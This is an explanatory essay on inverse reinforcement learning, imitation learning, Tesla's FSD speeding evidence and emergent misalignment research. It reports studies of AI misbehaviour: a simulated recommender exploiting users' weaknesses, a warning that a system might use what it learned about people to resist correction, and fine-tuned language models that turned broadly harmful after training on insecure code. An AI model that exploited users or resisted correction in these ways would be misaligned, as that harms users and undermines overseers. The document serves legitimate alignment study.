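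Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate many other mistakes too. The inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one if, in every situation, the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. The driver who brakes late on 10% of approaches meets this condition, but the tired driver doesn't. The guarantee applies only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no such protection against any mistake in its model.

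Skalse and Abate's later work is more worrying. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If the learner is wrong about how the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions do, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however small the mistake is.

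The cause is potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The bonus changes no choices as long as γ is the discount used to make them. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.98 when the person's is 0.99. At 0.98, adding 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward makes no difference to choices, so the learner can't rule out the resulting reward. At 0.99, the same addition leaves a penalty of 0.01Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is 100,000 in some state, the penalty is 1,000 each time the person arrives there.

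Skalse and Abate also show that tiny differences in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. For instance, a driver who brakes early on 50.1% of approaches appears to prefer braking early, but would appear to prefer braking late if the figure were 49.9%.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can differ from the assumed model by as little as one likes and still have a reward far from the inferred one. But to construct this demonstrator they had to place the bias at exactly the actions in the recordings, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity,

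expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the model and the person

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition excludes people who prefer chocolate to vanilla and would switch to vanilla if the chocolate improved. When it holds, making the model of the person more accurate tightens the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The learner's estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error could cause a huge error in the estimate.

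Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward fits best, which is rarely true, and mostly leave log-concavity unexamined. The Lunar Lander test also had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, so the inferred reward could not be distorted by shaping.

I think the two sets of results are compatible. A small mistake can be disastrous if the learner considers every possible reward, but disaster is much less likely if it considers only a few and the true one is among them. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the possibilities may help. Narrowing them is easy when the learner only has to infer where someone wants to land, but nobody has a short list that is sure to include what a person values in life.

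*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for one kind of mistake, where the demonstrator has a slightly wrong reward in mind but behaves exactly as someone with that reward would. It shows that the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's mistaken one.

### Learning the biases from data

A learner could try to infer people's biases instead of guessing them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong theory of the student's biases might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

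One method trains a neural network to turn goals into actions the way the demonstrator does, then searches for the goals that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. The method still assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also requires either knowledge of the demonstrator's goals in some of the tasks or a demonstrator who is close to rational. In the second case, the network starts out as a good planner and then adjusts.

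Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around a grid with rewards and penalties. One was optimal, two were prone to temptation, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each also had a version that made random errors. The scores below are the reward earned by acting on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six demonstrators of each kind:

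| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 87 | 47 |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Learned the biases, with some goals known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned the biases, starting from a good planner | 87 | 86 |
| Learned the biases, with neither advantage | 3 | 3 |
| Assumed perfect choice, with an exact planner in place of the network | 96 | 48 |

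The score of 3 is what one would expect from the planner-and-reward theorem when nothing tells the learner that people roughly pursue their goals. When some goals were known, learning the biases helped most with demonstrators who were both erratic and prone to temptation, scoring almost 99 where assuming noisy rationality scored about 76. When demonstrators made no random errors, learning the biases did no better than assuming perfect choice. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because those demonstrators generally reached the best location anyway, and the learner only needed to identify that location.

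They conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. That is fair for the first column, where the exact planner scored 96. In the second column, the exact planner did far worse than the networks that had learned the biases, so the evidence for learning biases is stronger than their conclusion suggests.

Other researchers specify a family of flaws in advance and estimate how strong each one is. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose memories fade, and recovers the rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 simulated steps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers language models' preferences from their choices in repeated games, while also estimating their impatience, occasional lapses and tendency to repeat themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*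 (2026) deals with demonstrators who are still learning the task, whereas most earlier methods assume a person's way of acting stays fixed. All three methods depend on the real flaw belonging to the chosen family.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a simpler option for human feedback on chatbot answers, which is to lower β wherever bias is likely so that suspect judgements count for less. This weakens the bias but doesn't correct it. If every judgement on some subject is biased in the same direction, the learner will still pick up that bias.

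### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

A demonstrator's bias can help a learner that understands it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so watching them reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver merges normally if they don't care about speed, but tries to overtake by going off the road if they care a lot.

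The learner needed ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units of information to identify the right reward out of four. It gained 0.70 from a driver who looked three steps ahead, 0.56 from one who looked five ahead, and 0.004 from one who looked seven ahead. In simpler simulated tasks, almost every kind of irrationality Chan and colleagues tried was, at some strength, more informative than perfect choice, given enough data.

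These gains require an accurate model of the bias. When the learner assumed noisy rationality but the demonstrator was systematically irrational, the inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. A rough model was often enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. These results make a strong case for modelling known biases, even crudely, though every demonstrator in these tests was simulated and had only one bias at a time.

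### Using people's weaknesses against them

A system that has learned people's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this makes knowledge of irrationality more dangerous than knowledge of values. A system that has learned only people's biases can influence what they do without giving them anything they value, whereas one that has learned only their values has to offer them some of what they want.

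They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one video a day for each user out of 1,000. Five features of a video appeal to the user's preferences, and five are tricks such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Users benefit only from the match with their preferences, and a score of 0 means that they would have been equally well off doing something else.

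A system that had information about users' preferences and weaknesses, and chose videos to get them watched, succeeded about 77% of the time and left users with an average score of −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would like best got it watched only 46% of the time, but its users scored about +3. Withholding information about weaknesses from the first kind of system protected users only temporarily, because the system inferred the weaknesses from what people watched, and users' scores fell as it did so.

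The simulation supports part of the argument. It shows that knowledge of people's weaknesses is harmful in a system with the wrong goal, but the difference between −2.4 and +3 came from the goal. Gorman and Armstrong recommend that machines learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then inferring values from them. That would be safer if it were possible, but a machine that learns from behaviour has to separate people's values from their biases, and the best methods do so by modelling the biases explicitly.

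It may therefore matter whether a machine learns to predict people before it learns what they want. Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to work by trial and error, adding assumptions about human values, seeing what the machine does and correcting it. During this process, the machine keeps getting better at predicting people while it is still wrong about what they want. Gorman and Armstrong warn that if it became powerful at that stage, it might use what it had learned about people to prevent further corrections.

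## Copying what demonstrators do wrong

Some drivers squeeze past cyclists every morning to save a few seconds. They do it deliberately, not because they are tired or haven't seen the cyclist. A car that learns from these drivers will squeeze past cyclists too, even if it copies their steering accurately, reacts to the right cues and infers their preferences correctly.

In faithful inheritance, the learner copies its demonstrators accurately, including their faults. Better copying reduces compounding error and causal confusion, and a better model of human error makes a learner less likely to infer wrong preferences from demonstrators' slips. Neither improvement removes an inherited fault, and more accurate copying reproduces it more exactly. One way to recognise inheritance is to ask whether the demonstrators would have done the same thing in the same situation. If they wouldn't have, the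 fault came from somewhere else.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

In 2021, the language model GPT-3 gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). It also said that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The first mistake shows that GPT-3 had not learned to multiply. The second is something people believe and write down, so a model that predicts human text well will tend to produce it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call the second kind an imitative falsehood, a false answer that the model's training text makes likely.

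A larger model usually learns its training text more thoroughly, so it should make fewer mistakes of its own, such as errors in arithmetic, but repeat more of the mistakes in the text, such as popular myths. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

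Odd phrasing could have confused the larger models, so Lin and colleagues also asked questions with the same wording pattern but no myth behind them. The larger models did better on those, which supports the explanation that they had learned the myths from people. The researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% figure doesn't measure its accuracy on everyday questions.

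These results no longer describe leading chatbots, which will now explain that the seven years of bad luck are a superstition. Developers now also train models with objectives other than imitating web text, as Lin and colleagues recommended. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a high score today could partly reflect memorised answers. But the reasoning still applies to models trained mainly by imitation, because a model that gets better at predicting what people say also gets better at predicting their mistakes.

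### Chess models that beat their teachers

An imitator can sometimes do better than the people it copies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is impossible under certain conditions, then shows how to get around the limit.

Suppose k players supply the training moves, and each is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A model that fits the data perfectly plays each move as often as the players do on average. If Sᵢ is the expected score of player i, then

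model's expected score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_k) / k

An average can't exceed its largest member, so the model can't beat the best player.

But a model doesn't have to play moves in the proportions it learned. Most systems have a setting called temperature, written τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the players choose three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the model does the same. At τ = 0.5, it plays them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, and at τ = 0.1, it plays the first move 99.9% of the time. As τ approaches 0, the model comes to play only the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

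Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on records of online chess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and results, without the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

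Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Lowering the temperature of the network trained on the weakest players raised the share of its moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 23% to 30%. The engine's estimate of the network's chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

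Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve because stronger players vary less in their choices, leaving fewer scattered errors to remove. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, but could measure it only in common positions, which are mostly near the beginning or end of a game. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert would have had.

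An imitator can sometimes outperform its teachers, but the method depends on the teachers making different mistakes.

### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

In one invented chess position, 40% of players find the best move and the rest are spread evenly over six bad ones, so each bad move gets 10%. In a second invented position, 40% again find the best move, but the other 60% all take a pawn that is a trap.

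| | Players who choose well | Model at τ = 1 | Model near τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread over six moves | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Everyone who errs takes the same pawn | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The individual players are equally good in both positions, but lowering the temperature removes the scattered errors completely and makes the model repeat the common error every time. Lin and colleagues ran their main test at temperature zero, where GPT-3 picks the most likely next token at each step. This works like a majority vote, and it gave no protection from superstitions because many of the people who wrote about broken mirrors had repeated the same one.

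The same thing happens with quantities such as speed. Suppose each driver's speed in a 30 km/h zone is

30 + b + eᵢ

where b is a habit that all the drivers share and eᵢ is a deviation that differs from driver to driver. If the individual deviations are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, then a learner that averages n drivers will be off by

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

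If drivers share a habit of driving 8 km/h too fast and individually deviate from that by about 6 km/h, the learner's expected squared error in estimating the right speed is 100 with one driver, 64.4 with a hundred and 64.004 with ten thousand. Adding drivers averages out the individual deviations but not the shared habit, so the learner's estimate becomes very precise but stays 8 km/h too high.

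Choosing better demonstrators would help with bad habits that demonstrators share. If a company recorded only drivers who keep to the speed limit, speeding would disappear from the data. But the company would have to know which habits to look for, and drivers who are careful about speed may share some other fault.

### Tesla's careful demonstrators

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla made a sensible attempt to choose good demonstrators by using trained operators, who drove about two million miles in Europe to produce some of its training data.

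Tesla also asked the regulators to let the car exceed the speed limit it had detected, in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic. It supported the request with 708 randomly selected moments from its European test fleet in which the car was already exceeding the detected limit. Excluding moments in very slow traffic left 680. In 98% of these, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was going slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

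This is evidence that the car keeps pace with traffic, but only weak evidence that its speed is appropriate. Every sample had to include another vehicle nearby, travelling in the same direction, so the analysis can't show how fast the car goes on an empty street. It also judges the car by comparing it with other drivers, so it can't detect a fault they share. A car doing 44 km/h in a 30 zone would pass the test if everyone else on the street were doing 44 too.

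Tesla says the function is partly meant to correct limits that the system has detected wrongly, which would be a good reason to have it. But the criteria for choosing the samples didn't include whether the detected limit was wrong.

### The Belgian test

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and Belgium and a few other countries followed. In July, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists tested the system over three days and about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits* (2026).

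johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the group's own summary, reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region. On those stretches it averaged 44 km/h, and more when traffic was flowing freely. The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, the car went too fast in 42% of the cases examined. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to.

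The group also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. It may have learned this good behaviour from its demonstrators too.

The car may have been speeding because it used the wrong limit, rather than because it had copied human drivers. According to the summary, it displayed the wrong limit to the driver in the great majority of the 30 km/h zones. Often it recognised the 30 sign at the roadside and then showed a limit of 50. If the car was also using 50 as the limit for its own driving, 44 km/h was within that limit.

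That would be a fault in how the system works out the speed limit, which may be especially hard to get right in Brussels. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the general limit there is 30 km/h, with higher limits on certain major roads. Software that defaults to 50 km/h in built-up areas would be wrong on most streets.

A third possibility is that engineers allowed the speeding on purpose. FSD had a permitted margin above the limit, and Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla is reducing it in Europe. A 50% margin over a limit of 30 km/h allows 45 km/h, so an average of 44 km/h is also consistent with this explanation. The margin alone can't account for speeds above 45 km/h where the car identified the limit correctly, but it would allow up to 75 km/h where the car mistook the limit for 50.

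These causes can work together. When engineers allow a car to exceed the speed limit by some margin, they set its maximum speed, but another part of the system must set its actual speed. If that part is a network trained on human driving, it may speed within the margin much as people do.

To separate the causes, testers could look only at the stretches where the screen correctly showed 30. If the car kept to 30 there, the wrong limit was the problem. If it still sped, and its speed varied from street to street with local drivers' speeds, copying would be a much better explanation. For now, the wrong limit seems the best supported cause of the speeding in 30 km/h zones, because the testers could see it on the screen. Copying may have contributed, but the published findings don't establish that it did.

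The attempts to overtake cyclists probably have a different cause. johanna.be attributes them to the car's failure to recognise what kind of street it was on. Drivers do nothing wrong when they pass a cyclist with plenty of room on an ordinary road, but overtaking this way is illegal on a Belgian cycle street, so a car that does it there is making an error caused by distribution shift. Belgium is not among the eight countries that Tesla lists as having the most miles in its European programme.

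Regulators have meanwhile dealt with the speed directly. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, called on EU countries to reject two of FSD's speed-related functions. The German transport ministry supported a 10% margin, arguing that going slightly over the limit can help traffic flow, Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. RDW approved the lower margin in November. EU countries may vote on 15 December on wider approval of the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

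A 10% margin would limit the car to 33 km/h in a 30 zone, whether its speeding comes from copying or from the old margin. It would help little if the car took the limit to be 50, because the car could then drive at 55. The German reasoning also deliberately accepts a small, fixed amount of the speeding common among human drivers.

### Errors that no demonstrator would make

Other reported faults look even less like copied human errors. After driving with FSD for 100 days, researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) wrote that it often drove more precisely than a person could. But it weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small local bridge, and it had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools. The researchers describe some of its mistakes as ones an experienced driver would not make, so copying experienced drivers is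 a poor explanation for them.

Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is reviewing a petition that claims Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. The agency counts about 1,000 of these taxis. Any speeding could come from copying human drivers, many of whom speed past schools, or from the trouble with timed limits that the Queensland researchers saw.

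NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.88 million Teslas. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. Most reports involved cars running red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic.

In some of these incidents, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive off while the light was still red, whereas people who run red lights usually speed up as the light changes. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A general habit of jumping lights should have produced incidents at many junctions, so the repeated failures at this one suggest that something about the junction caused them.

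The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and its current status is unclear. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese article from September, incidents continued in the months after the investigation opened. In November, Hill and Parkinson identified three more deaths in crashes where federal records list FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot system as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Redactions in those records limit what outsiders can learn about the cause.

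### A human habit that engineers programmed

Teslas once rolled through stop signs, as many American drivers do, so it would have been natural to say that the cars had learned this from their demonstrators.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes the rolling stop as a function that Tesla introduced in October 2020, so the cars hadn't learned it by copying human drivers. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the owner had enabled the function and several other conditions were met. For example, the car had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars near the junction, and every road into it had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in 2022 and removed the function with a software update.

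The human habit may still have inspired the feature, but somebody made a written decision to include it in the cars. NHTSA could read the conditions for its use, and Tesla could switch it off. If a network had learned the habit from recordings, there would be no such list of conditions, and removing the habit would require changing the training data, adding a penalty or separately limiting what the network may do.

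Tesla's newer system could in principle have learned rolling stops by imitation. In tests on fixed routes through six European cities, Tesla's safety drivers intervened at 7% of stop signs but only 0.3% of pedestrian crossings. If the system had copied human drivers, we would expect a gap like this, since people are laxer about stop signs than about pedestrians. But a safety driver might also intervene because the car had missed a sign or chosen a poor position, so the figures don't identify the cause.

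### Fewer collisions despite the speeding

Tesla's own figures suggest that its system is much safer than people driving without it. The table compares the system with people driving Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking. It gives major collisions (those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint) per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | With FSD | Driven by a person |
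|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The rule is fair because otherwise a driver who grabbed the wheel at the last moment would make the system look safer than it was.

Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't account for traffic, weather, time of day or how hard the driving was, and that drivers choose when to turn the system on. If they tend to take over in heavy rain, collisions there count against human drivers. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not estimates of FSD's effect. The figures also measure the system together with a supervising human, who may have prevented some of the crashes it would have had alone. Newmobility.news reports that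 Norway's road authority called the statistics "self-produced".

If the difference is real, it is consistent with the speeding. Many crashes begin with a lapse, such as looking at a phone, that most drivers would not have made at that moment. A network that learns from many drivers should average out such lapses, as the chess models averaged out blunders, but averaging doesn't remove habits that most drivers share, such as speeding. We would therefore expect a good imitator of human drivers to crash less than they do and speed about as much. Tesla's record is compatible with this, but also with the simpler explanation that a driver and the software watching the road together miss less than a driver alone.

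### Learning to drive without human examples

Developers can keep a driving system from inheriting human drivers' habits by not training it to copy those drivers. *DriveZero* (2026), a September report from a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a two-stage method for doing this.

In the first stage, a "teacher" network starts from random settings and learns to drive by reinforcement learning in simulation. Recordings of real traffic supply the starting scenes and the destinations, but the teacher never trains to match what the human driver did. It receives the exact position of everything around it, and at each step it earns

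reward = bonus for reaching the goal + (1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆

Each q is a score between 0 and 1 for some aspect of safety, compliance or comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a smooth ride can't make up for a score of zero on safety. A serious event such as a collision brings a penalty instead and ends the run.

The finished teacher can't drive from cameras, so in the second stage the researchers let it drive from each moment in a set of recordings and train a camera-based "student" to match its path. The student therefore still learns by imitation, though from a machine, and can inherit the teacher's faults, including any that come from a badly written reward.

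On NAVSIM, the test that simulates a planned path for a few seconds, the best version of the student scored 95.3. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The components of the score show where the difference came from:

| | Human driver | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Keeping a safe time from a collision | 100 | 97.3 |
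| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The student won by making more progress, while the human drivers did slightly better on all three measures of safety. *DriveZero* illustrates the difference with scenes where the human hesitated or stayed stopped although the road ahead was clear. Some of those drivers were probably just slow, but others may have been responding to something the simulation doesn't represent, such as a pedestrian's expression.

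NAVSIM's score also doesn't measure whether a system keeps to the speed limit. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a system trained this way still speeds as human drivers do, which is one of the main things we would want to know.

On nuPlan, which simulates 15-second scenes of recorded traffic, the teacher outscored a replay of the human driver in every setting. In the fairest comparison, where the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements, it led by between 0.5 and 4 points out of 100. Its lead was much larger when the other vehicles could react, but a replay can't respond to changes in traffic as a real driver would.

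The most informative experiment changed only the paths that the student copied. The student scored 93.92 with recorded human paths and 93.61 with the teacher's paths. It scored 94.41 when the researchers also had the teacher drive to different destinations from the same starting scene, which a recording can't show because the human driver went only one way. On this test, replacing human demonstrations with artificial ones didn't help by itself, and the gain came from having a demonstrator that could produce new examples on request. That is an argument for reinforcement learning, but it's hardly evidence that human faults had been holding the student back.

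Other groups have gone further and trained cars largely through self-play, in which they drive among copies of themselves. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) uses real maps but no human actions or recorded traffic. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a model that started near the edge of the road drifted off it when trained by behaviour cloning, but slowed down and steered back into its lane after self-play training.

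Driving suits these methods because a simulator can detect when cars collide, and engineers can write down most of what they want. Waymo's earlier work on rare dangers also used a handwritten reward. Whoever writes the reward decides which human habits to leave out, and can put one back, as Tesla did with the rolling stop.

People may also find it hard to share a road with a car trained without human driving data. Drivers rely on one another's habits to judge things like who will go first where a road narrows, and copies of one network trained together could settle on a different convention. *DriveZero* cites work by Cornelisse and colleagues in which a small amount of human driving data nudged self-play towards conventions that suit people. Developers who add such data still have to decide which common habits a car should learn so that it is predictable, and which it should not learn, such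 as driving at 38 in a 30 zone.

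## Faulty demonstrations whose effects spread

A car that copies drivers who squeeze past cyclists has inherited a fault. If the same recordings also made it block ambulances and drive at pedestrians, which none of those drivers did, the fault would have generalised. When narrow fine-tuning does this to a language model, it is called emergent misalignment. Good conduct can spread too, as it did from OpenAI's health conversations to coding. Inherited faults are visible in the demonstrations, but a fault that has generalised can appear where the demonstrations contain nothing suspicious.

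### Insecure code and its two controls

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

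Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected. Its fairer figure is 6%, from a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the model stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either.

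In the teaching control, the model learned to write the same code but the effects did not spread, which suggests that the security holes alone did not cause the spread. The apparent intent was different. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program seems malicious, or at best careless, while giving a teacher the flawed example they asked for is helpful.

### What sort of character would say this?

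One explanation is that the model infers a character from the examples. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on that example should make the assistant more like that character in general.

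This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose that when nobody wants a security hole, a conscientious programmer leaves one in 1% of answers and a saboteur does so in 50%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the author is a saboteur by 50. Even if those odds start at one to a million, four such answers raise them to about six to one. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers supply it almost every time, so the answers are almost no evidence of which one wrote them. A neural network doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and an incompetent programmer would be a third possibility.

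The account also covers cases without malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which then stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned a character's manner in one domain and kept it in others. Excessive agreement and confident fabrication carried over strongly, and evil less strongly.

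If this is right, the apparent reason for an action can matter as much as the action. The recordings from outside the school did not show the drivers' motives. In such cases, a language model may infer what kind of person usually acts that way, and then behave like that person elsewhere. A developer who checks only what the answers contain would treat Betley's insecure code and the teaching version as the same data. A model could also learn different things from an honest mistake and a deliberate one, even when the words are identical. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports evidence in this direction, finding that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment.

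### Removing the persona during training

If fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned, there should be some trace of it inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components people can try to interpret. They found that a component they called the "toxic persona" was more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding this component to the original model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed their misalignment. Reasoning models rewarded for bad advice also sometimes mentioned adopting another persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

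In July 2026 Nadaf ran a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model:

1. Give the model the same response to read twice, once described as coming from a reckless speaker and once from a cautious one. The words are identical, so any difference in internal activity reflects who the speaker is supposed to be.
2. Do this in four unrelated domains, including code, and keep the part of the difference that they share.
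3. Fine-tune the model on bad advice while deleting that part from its internal activity throughout training.

| Treatment | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona component deleted | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random component deleted | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona component added strongly | 45.4% |

Nadaf extracted the component before any of this fine-tuning, so the bad advice can't have created it. That is good evidence that a pre-existing representation of a reckless speaker is involved.

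It's weaker evidence that the component is specific to the *spread* of bad behaviour. Deleting the component also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, whose score fell from 0.90 to zero. The deletion may simply have left the model unable to represent a bad character. Nadaf points out that the two results aren't independent, because both scores come from the same scale of how aligned an answer is. The random component may also have carried less of the model's ordinary activity. Deleting the persona component after training had finished removed about 36% of the misalignment, so the behaviour, once formed, may not depend on that component alone.

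Nadaf's model didn't reproduce the original contrast in its answers either. It gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. At the first step of training, the insecure code did push the model harder towards misaligned answers, as expected, but only slightly.

### Explanations without a character

Another explanation is that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler change than "give harmful answers about medicine and nothing else", and training tends to find the simpler one. *Knowingly Wrong* notes that Soligo and colleagues argue for this explanation. It is compatible with the persona account, since a bad character the model has already learned could be what makes the broad change easy.

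In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree more sharply with the persona account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the centre of the fine-tuning data. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that had merely been told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same.

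They also looked for a single internal direction behind all the misalignment and didn't find one. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was nearly unrelated to the medical one. Removing the code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

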